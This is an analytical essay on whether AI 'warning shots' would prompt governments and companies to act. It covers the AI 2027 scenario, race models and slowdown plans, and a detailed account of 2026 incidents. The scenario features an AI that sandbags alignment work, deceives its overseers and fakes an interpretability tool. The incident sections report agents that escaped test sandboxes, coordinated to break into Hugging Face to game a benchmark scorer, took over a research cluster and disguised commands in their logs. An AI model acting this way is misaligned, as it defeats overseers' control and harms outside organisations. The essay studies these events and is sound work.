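The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is evidence against the idea that harm must cross borders before governments respond. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow (June 1963) and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests (August 1963). This gives some hope that AI near misses will be enough to make governments act. But a near miss can also reassure people. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* includes the example of someone who hears how often the Cold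 War almost turned nuclear and concludes that nuclear war was never going to happen, since no city has been hit by a nuclear bomb since 1945.

Hindsight makes the conditions for government action look clearer than they were. An observer in 1985 could have judged the politics of ozone unfavourable, given ten years of industry lobbying and a president who disliked regulation. Analysts who know that a treaty followed are more likely to notice the reasons it was possible. Kingdon's idea of policy windows has the same problem, because it is hard to tell that a window was open until somebody has used it.

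The number of treaties may also be a poor measure of how well governments respond to a disaster. The Three Mile Island accident led to no treaties, but it did more to make American reactors safe than the Chernobyl treaties did, because those dealt only with what happens after an accident. If most of the leading AI companies are in a few countries, strict laws there could reduce the risk of disempowerment more than a weak agreement among all countries.

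The cases are fairly good evidence that governments respond faster when officials and experts have already done the preparatory work. The IAEA's guidelines are the clearest example. We can't use these cases to estimate the probability that governments would respond well to an AI disaster, and there is no obvious way to estimate it from history.

### Whether AI is more like a war than an accident

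David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* that people are comparing AI with the wrong things, such as nuclear reactors. Politicians could wait for an accident before regulating reactors because their own lives weren't clearly at stake. A single AI disaster could kill everyone, including them, and might come without warning. He thinks politicians who understand this will treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power, and won't need to see a catastrophe first.

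His best example is nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive an atomic bomb would be before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on the details. He also thinks that many people ignore AI risk because they haven't heard much about it, which is easier to fix than indifference. Job losses could turn voters against AI even without a disaster, and he has seen concern grow very quickly since the start of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in has helped, although it killed nobody. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* also describes a shift in AI policy since the break-in.

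One commenter replied that most people instead change their minds when something visceral happens, and that they find it hard to learn from history and even harder from abstract predictions. If that is true of politicians too, a sound argument that AI could kill them may have little effect. The commenter added that the experience needn't be real, and suggested detailed stories, films or even a video game about AI getting out of control.

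Three Mile Island offers some support for this. The film *The China Syndrome* gave people a vivid picture of a reactor accident just before they heard about a real one, and may have made them readier to believe the worst. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* similarly argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people already prepared to see it as one. But a real accident followed the film, so this case doesn't show that fiction alone would be enough.

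COVID-19 is a problem for Krueger's argument because it threatened leaders personally. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, spent several days in intensive care in April 2020, and Donald Trump was hospitalized with the disease that October. Neither country became well prepared for the next pandemic as a result. Krueger could reply that most leaders who caught the virus recovered, while nobody would recover from the disaster he has in mind. That difference would make AI more frightening, but leaders would then have to act on an argument instead of on experience.

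The nuclear example also partly contradicts his argument. The American government understood the danger of atomic weapons before anyone had used one. It feared that Germany would get the bomb, so it tried to build one first.

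## Responding to a warning during a race

Fear of a rival could shape the response to an AI warning in the same way. A company that discovers its AI is dangerous may expect that if it stops, a competitor will build something just as dangerous. It then has to weigh the risk of continuing against the risk of coming second.

### The warning in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed fictional story about this choice. An American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its closest rival, a Chinese company called DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research. It also handles the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily work.

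OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Copies of it do better at some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts their processing, as if they had been doing the work badly on purpose. Tools for reading the model's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about AI takeover and deception, even during unrelated tasks. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they look bad. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have an older model help design a more transparent replacement, even if the replacement is less capable.

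In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments hold summits to demand a pause. This is about as strong as a warning can get without a disaster. But the White House also worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and it responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives to help run the company.

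The worried researchers tell the Committee that Agent-4 might take over if OpenBrain keeps relying on it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged DeepCent or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

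The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear, but only because Agent-4 is now more careful. About ten human alignment researchers try to supervise 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each working at 60 times human speed. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following OpenBrain's rules. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the Committee stop, and ensures that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which passes every test but wrongly reports that those thoughts are harmless.

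China is three months behind by November, and its leader is frightened enough to offer major concessions in return for a pause. The Americans refuse because they think they are winning.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the story's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. So even a successful response to the warning could leave most people with no say in their future.

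Both endings have the same evidence and the same rival, and two changed votes would have reversed the decision. But a system as capable as Agent-4 might have been able to win the vote. The slowdown ending is believable only if Agent-4 is much better at research than at politics, or if the Committee can decide before Agent-4 finds out. Kokotajlo and colleagues also consider it very plausible that nobody would catch such a system.

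### How seriously to take the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They discarded many drafts before reaching one they found plausible. They wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They call much of the scenario guesswork and say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The 6–4 vote is part of the plot and doesn't mean they put the chance of racing at 60%.

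The early stages of *AI 2027* look reasonable so far. In the scenario, AI assistants speed up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, which is compatible with Anthropic's report that it had not seen a sustained doubling in its own pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents would catch on that year, though the post's author, Scott Alexander, helped write the scenario and so isn't a neutral judge.

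The later dates now look early, even to the people who chose them. In the July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for AI to fully automate AI research. The group's next big scenario puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't intervene. A scenario's date isn't the same as a median forecast, so the gap doesn't show exactly how far their views have moved. Accurate predictions about coding agents would be weak evidence of how a committee would vote.

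OpenBrain's lead may be unrealistic too. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) points out that several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. In its version of the scenario, two other American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. A company with a one-month lead could hardly finish investigating a warning before its rivals caught up.

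### A race in which the danger cancels out

The Committee in *AI 2027* might simply have made a bad decision. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that rational players could race towards disaster even if they understood the danger perfectly. His model has two players, such as two countries. One deploys AGI first and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. The model uses five quantities:

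- V is the value of AGI if it turns out to be aligned;
- π is the probability that it is aligned;
- D is what a catastrophe costs each player if it isn't;
- I is the cost of deploying it;
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower.

The leader's expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player who expects the other to deploy AGI will try to go first if L is greater than F. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. If the follower gets less than half of the value, going first is better whenever

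V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This condition does not depend on D, the size of the catastrophe, because holding back provides no protection. A player who holds back still suffers the catastrophe if the other player's AI is misaligned.

For example, suppose AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the follower gets nothing.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each player 2,000 |
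|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff | −130 | −330 |
| Follower's expected payoff | −200 | −400 |
| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |

Both players would be better off if neither deployed AGI, since each would then get 0. But a player who thinks the other is about to deploy it would rather deploy and lose 130 than hold back and lose 200. Making the catastrophe twice as bad doesn't change that preference.

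Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". In the example, going first beats going second whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 262.5. When the cost of a catastrophe doubles, the second threshold rises to 512.5 and the first stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players race towards an expected loss. (Tan's proof subtracts one threshold from the other in the wrong order and makes a sign error, but the conclusion is correct.)

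Nuclear deterrence works differently in his account. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't either, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant both sides are to start it.

### What a warning does to the race

Tan concludes that a warning shot won't slow the race unless it changes the players' payoffs. His examples are an automated trader that crashes financial markets and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Such events might persuade both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. That would raise D, but D doesn't affect which player wants to go first.

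However, these incidents would also be evidence that AI is less likely to be aligned. In Tan's equation, this can weaken the incentive to race by lowering π, the chance of alignment. If a warning cut π in the example from 80% to 40%, the advantage of going first would fall from 70 to 30. The advantage would disappear only if π fell below 10%.

A warning can also speed up the race if players think they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose each player's AI has its own chance of being aligned, and the follower still gets nothing. The advantage of going first becomes

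L − F = π(own)V − I + D(π(own) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the benefit a player sees in keeping a more dangerous AI from being deployed first. The table below uses the same values for V and I as before.

| What the player believes | Chance own AI is aligned | Chance rival's AI is aligned | Cost of catastrophe | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 70% | 1,000 | 170 |
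| A catastrophe would be twice as bad | 80% | 70% | 2,000 | 270 |
| Both AIs are less safe than they seemed | 50% | 40% | 1,000 | 140 |
| The rival's AI is much less safe | 70% | 40% | 1,000 | 360 |
| The player's own AI is less safe | 60% | 70% | 1,000 | −50 |

The effect of a warning therefore depends on whose AI it seems to discredit. A company may see an accident at a competitor as a reason to hurry. If it catches its own AI misbehaving, it may be willing to let a competitor go first, but only if it thinks the competitor's AI is safer. OpenBrain's evidence was about its own model, but nobody in the story had much reason to trust DeepCent's model either.

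Companies are unlikely to think that way about their rivals. Tan points out that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified building advanced AI partly by arguing that the alternatives would be worse. If each of them believes this, an incident at one company could make the others feel it is more important that they win.

### If the rival might also wait

The danger cancels out only because a player who waits is sure that the rival will deploy AGI. Suppose instead that the rival deploys it with probability p, and that otherwise nobody does and both players get 0. In the original example, waiting is then worth −200p and deploying first is worth −130, so waiting is better if p is below 65%.

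The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal. If each player would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, waiting is better whenever p, the chance that the rival does not wait, is below 82.5%. If each would lose 10,000, the threshold rises to 96.5%. A player who greatly fears a catastrophe might therefore wait even with only a small chance that the rival will too.

Tan would reply that his model describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate. He contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race before they start. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Both results can be right, because a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public accident might therefore slow a race more than one a company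 keeps secret, since each side would know that the other had seen it.

A longer wait also gives a rival more time to deploy AGI. If a rival has a 10% chance of doing so in any month, it has a 72% chance of doing so within a year, which is already too high for waiting to be worthwhile in the original example. Extra rivals also raise the risk. If there are five and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%.

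In Tan's model, the players race despite understanding the risk. In *AI 2027*, China had offered to stop, so the Americans had good reason to think it might. They refused to negotiate because they wanted to win and Agent-5 had deceived them about the danger. Verification would help Tan's players most, while OpenBrain's leaders, who have misjudged the risk, also need better evidence about the AI.

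### Whether the cost is really the same for both

Tan assumes that a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it. This is reasonable for human extinction but less so for a smaller disaster, which might do most of its damage in the country that caused it and lead to lawsuits or prosecutions there. In the original example, the advantage of going first disappears if a catastrophe lowers the leader's payoff by 1,350 and the follower's by 1,000. Fear of smaller disasters could therefore make developers more careful even if fear of extinction didn't.

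The assumption can also make a race look less likely than it is, because a government might see a rival's success as a disaster in itself. If living under the rival's aligned AI lowers the follower's payoff by a further 50, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 110.

Tan suggests making the costs unequal. A developer would deposit a large sum before deploying AGI and forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. By his formula, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of a catastrophe to one player, so that the leader accounts for the harm to both. He admits nobody could afford this for a worldwide catastrophe, but thinks a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

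His other suggestion is to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower about 49% of AGI's value would raise the threshold for racing from 12.5 to 512.5, the value at which deploying AGI becomes worthwhile for the two players together. A warning could help by persuading governments to adopt either measure. But a company that expects to win has little reason to share the prize, so the promise would be easier to make before anyone knows who is ahead.

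### When developers choose how careful to be

Tan's players decide whether to go first, but real developers also decide how much care to take. OpenAI, for instance, paused some of its training in 2026 with rivals close behind. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this choice. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

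The teams also have an "enmity", e, which measures how much they mind losing. If e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself. If e is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team will take more risks to overtake the leader as long as winning at its own safety level s is better than letting the leader win at s + Δ. This is true when

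s > (1 − e)(s + Δ)

The second team stops taking further risks when its safety level, s, falls to (1 − e)Δ/e. The leader can keep its safety level Δ higher than that and still win, so it chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The chance falls to 60% if enmity is 0.5, and to zero if enmity is 0.2 or less. A larger lead also lowers the risk, because the leader can take more care without losing.

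In this model, a warning that makes disaster look worse should make the leader more careful. Enmity measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster, so it falls when disaster looks worse. Tan gets a different result because his players can't make AI safer by choosing to go second. In practice, a frightened company might keep racing but use more of its lead to work on safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that information about rivals can increase the danger. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about the end of a race, when a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Inspections could reassure both sides earlier, while neither was close to AGI.

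### Plans for buying time

If a lead allows a developer to act on a warning, the obvious next step is to make the lead longer. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how governments could do this. Its six authors include Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The scenario recommends Plan A and briefly describes four other plans. Zvi Mowshowitz lists all five in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

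| Plan | What happens | Who has to be willing | How much time it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Coordinated slowdown | The United States and China agree to slow down and inspect each other | Both governments | About a decade |
| B: Fight China | The United States sabotages rival projects | The US government | As long as the sabotage works |
| C: Burn the lead | The leading company uses its lead to work on safety | The leading company | No more than its lead |
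| D: Race | Companies build superintelligence as fast as they can | Nobody | None |
| S: Shut it all down | Governments stop the development of more advanced AI | Enough governments to enforce a ban | As long as the ban holds |

Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly following Plan D. He compares Plan C to the events of *AI 2027*, with somewhat more awareness of the danger.

Kokotajlo doubts that the few months available under Plan C would be enough to solve alignment. Because an AI might make a treacherous turn, researchers couldn't rely on trying a fix and seeing whether it worked. They might also have to halt and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence. He expects alignment to take more than a year, and thinks that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers working alone. He thinks a few more years might be enough if they had trustworthy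 AI researchers to help them.

Tan's model includes a simple formula for the value of extra time. After t years of safety research, the chance that AI is aligned is

π(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and λ measures how quickly research makes AI safer. If λ is 0.5, two years of research give a 63% chance. Another two months raise it to only 66%, but another ten years raise it to 99.8%. The 0.5 is invented, and the formula assumes that research always makes AI safer, which might not be true if AI systems hid their failures.

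### How the slowdown would work

Under Plan A, the United States and China would find nearly all of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. AI would keep improving under limits that the two countries would raise by agreement. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems, inside secure data centres, to work on alignment. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

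Companies would also have to publish their AI research, which would help others catch up. In Tan's terms, inspections would make each country more confident that the other was waiting, and open research would mean that a country would lose less by coming second.

The biggest danger is that the deal collapses. By then the world could have 10 or 100 times as many chips, so a new race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the two countries to arrange for data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it fails. This would remove the overhang of chips, but each country would have to trust that the destruction would happen.

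The inspection technology would also take one or two years to prepare. OpenBrain's Committee had only a two-month lead, so Plan A would have been useless to it unless governments had acted well beforehand. *AI 2040* avoids this problem by having the warnings come earlier. A series of alarming AI models convinces the American government that it is losing control, and the president elected in 2028 starts to act in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

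That president also decides well because *AI 2040* deliberately portrays American leaders as wise. It tries to portray China and other countries realistically, but it doesn't claim that the United States would act this way. The scenario is therefore a reason to think that an early response could help, but not evidence that a warning would produce one.

### How much risk would remain

*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. He also thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions.

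Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without such a deal, an invented figure that fits his "more likely than not", and 15% with one. The overall risk is then about 58% if the chance of a deal is 5%, and 51% if it is 20%. Although a deal would come with a risk three-quarters lower, the chance of one reduces the overall risk by less than ten percentage points because a deal probably won't happen. As with the earlier forecasts about an international pause, the deal itself might not account for all of the difference between 60% and 15%.

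Greenblatt agrees that Plan A is unlikely, but he thinks pushing for something like it is worthwhile because even a partial or badly executed version would help. He considers verification and openness the most important parts. If he is right, comparing only the full plan with no deal understates the value of pushing for it.

Soares thinks Plan A wouldn't work as written. He expects people who study alignment with the help of AI to settle on wrong answers, and to continue with current methods when they should give them up. But he thinks the attempt might produce enough frightening evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S. He sees Plan A as useful mainly because it would leave time for more warnings.

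The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a shutdown but expects it to be unstable. The history of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, gives some support to this view. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A shutdown might have to last much longer than New START did, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and make secret projects easier. A slowdown that lets AI advance also gives both countries something to gain by staying in the deal.

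In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI compare four responses that overlap with these plans. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Response | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war between major powers |
|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low |
| US government project to win the race | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | Medium |
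| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Medium | High |

They consider every option except a halt unacceptably dangerous. Their ratings also show the problem with Plan B, which is that sabotage might allow more time to work on alignment, but the targeted country could treat it as an act of war.

Other critics doubt that the danger is real. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds all of *AI 2040* implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. If he is right, coming second would be much less harmful than Tan assumes, and a company that saw a warning could reasonably stop even without a treaty.

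A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks politicians see AI and China as separate issues and would be more likely to respond to public anger by taking over the AI companies. That would end the race between American companies, but the government itself would then be racing China.

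## The 2026 agent incidents as a warning shot, and the response to them

In July 2026, OpenAI was in a milder version of OpenBrain's position when it learned that hundreds of its AI agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take over the company or the world. But they had cooperated for days without permission, and OpenAI didn't discover the attack until it was over.

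### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit flaws in software. Each task identifies one flaw in a program, which the agent must use to find a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

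OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But it let them download software through an internal service, and some agents found ways to use that service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released publicly.

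Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), had described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. They had read the benchmark's published paper and believed the scorer would check how they got the code, so they set up joint projects to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

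All of this was pointless, since OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the code.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

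The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised some commands as others. When the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

### How long it took to notice

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during training |
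| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal software service |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, which erases the board, and agents create a new one |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
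| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The alert that started the investigation came 68 days after the first message. Warning signs had been present for most of that time, but the people who dealt with the crash in July didn't know what the other team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had also got into other outside companies' systems.

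OpenAI already had software that reads its models' reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

The damage was fairly small. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained access to the company's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Separately, they took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said in Fortune that the agents were exploring what they could do, fairly cautiously, and weren't trying to break anything.

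The damage was limited partly because of the choice of target. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

### Other incidents

Hugging Face was one of several victims in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It announced a fourth incident in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number covers any activity OpenAI's review classed as unauthorised, not just attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

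The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in a simulation. In 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though the company didn't report a break-in.

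### How companies responded

OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the research model and moved staff to security and alignment. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

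Employees at AI companies had also signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Sam Altman told reporters that the petition was "very important" and that OpenAI had helped with the wording. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

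Eight days after the essay, another OpenAI research model escaped, using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate when they shouldn't have been able to, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It also moved training to what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world".

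On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier outside review had also found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

At the end of September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests. This may be the most encouraging response, because OpenAI gave up a product over a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone. OpenBrain's Committee failed to take a similar step in the race ending of *AI 2027*, even though OpenBrain, like OpenAI, had an older model to fall back on.

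### How governments responded

Some of the government measures that people associate with the break-in were already under way. In June, Donald Trump had signed an executive order that set up a system for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. The White House later sent AI companies a draft framework for these tests and called it voluntary, although Mowshowitz thinks it is mandatory in practice.

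In response to the break-in, some members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their AI systems at any time, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for safety tests and incident disclosure to be compulsory. But Altman said "Not really" when a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up during his visit to Washington to show officials and lawmakers a new model.

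In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would take the dialogue further at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week. He expected them to share ways of testing models before release and of keeping people in control of the technology (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

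Trump was reluctant to go further, saying in September that he didn't want new guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to set up internal controls and hire outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

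| Measure | Under way before the break-in? | Legally binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Government vetting of new models | Yes, under the June order | The draft testing framework is officially voluntary |
| Shutdown bill | No | Only if it becomes law |
| OpenAI's training pauses | No | No |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | No | No |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and alert channel | Partly, since Xi had already warned about AI escaping human control | No, it is an agreement between governments |
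| White House accord | No | No |

The companies therefore made most of the practical changes themselves, and they could abandon them at any time. OpenAI decided when to pause, what counted as fixing the problem and when to resume. A company that finds its own AI misbehaving has more reason to slow down than one watching a rival's accident, as Tan's race model would predict. But that reason may not last once the company believes it has fixed its AI.

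The alert channel resembles the early-notification treaty that followed Chernobyl and, like that treaty, wouldn't make an accident less likely. Trump and Xi agreed to the channel about nine weeks after OpenAI's announcement, whereas governments took five months to adopt the Chernobyl treaties, though those treaties were binding. A three-month takeoff that started on the day of OpenAI's announcement would have finished before Bessent described what the dialogue would cover.

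### Whether it was a warning shot

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It concludes that powerful agents need better training, monitoring and security, and that progress should slow when these can't keep up. Soares, who used the same phrase to the Associated Press, thinks people should stop making AI smarter, which he expects to require cooperation between countries. Someone could accept OpenAI's conclusion and still want to build superintelligence as soon as the safeguards were ready.

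The pseudonymous writer Gwern noticed this problem during the debate over Microsoft's Sydney persona, writing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what one person regards as a warning another will dismiss as a minor, easily patched bug. People can agree on everything the agents did at Hugging Face and still disagree about whether it was a warning, because calling it one requires believing that it resembles something much worse.

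Several experts doubted that the incident showed misalignment. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the AI hadn't "gone rogue" but had done what OpenAI asked and cheated along the way. He said this the day after OpenAI's announcement, and the later investigation makes it harder to defend. The instructions allowed agents to use only the flaw named in the task, but many of the agents discussed that rule at length and then put enormous effort into getting around it. Woodward is right that they showed no sign of malice or of wanting power for its own sake, but a system can be misaligned without either.

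Another objection is that nobody should have been surprised, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. Part of this objection is well supported. In tests after the break-in, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, there would have been about seven instead of 700, and seven agents might never have found one another.

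But developers have to test powerful models without all their safeguards to find out what they can do. They also use unfinished models inside the company before releasing them. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous system can start working against its developers without leaving OpenBrain's computers, so a safeguard that works only on released products wouldn't help.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks the story suited OpenAI. The company wanted to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to take a model's danger as a sign of its power. That may explain some of OpenAI's language, such as calling the break-in "unprecedented", but it can't explain the break-in itself. Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to the police five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies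 say*. OpenAI also later admitted that its staff had missed signs of trouble for weeks, which it would have had little reason to invent for investors.

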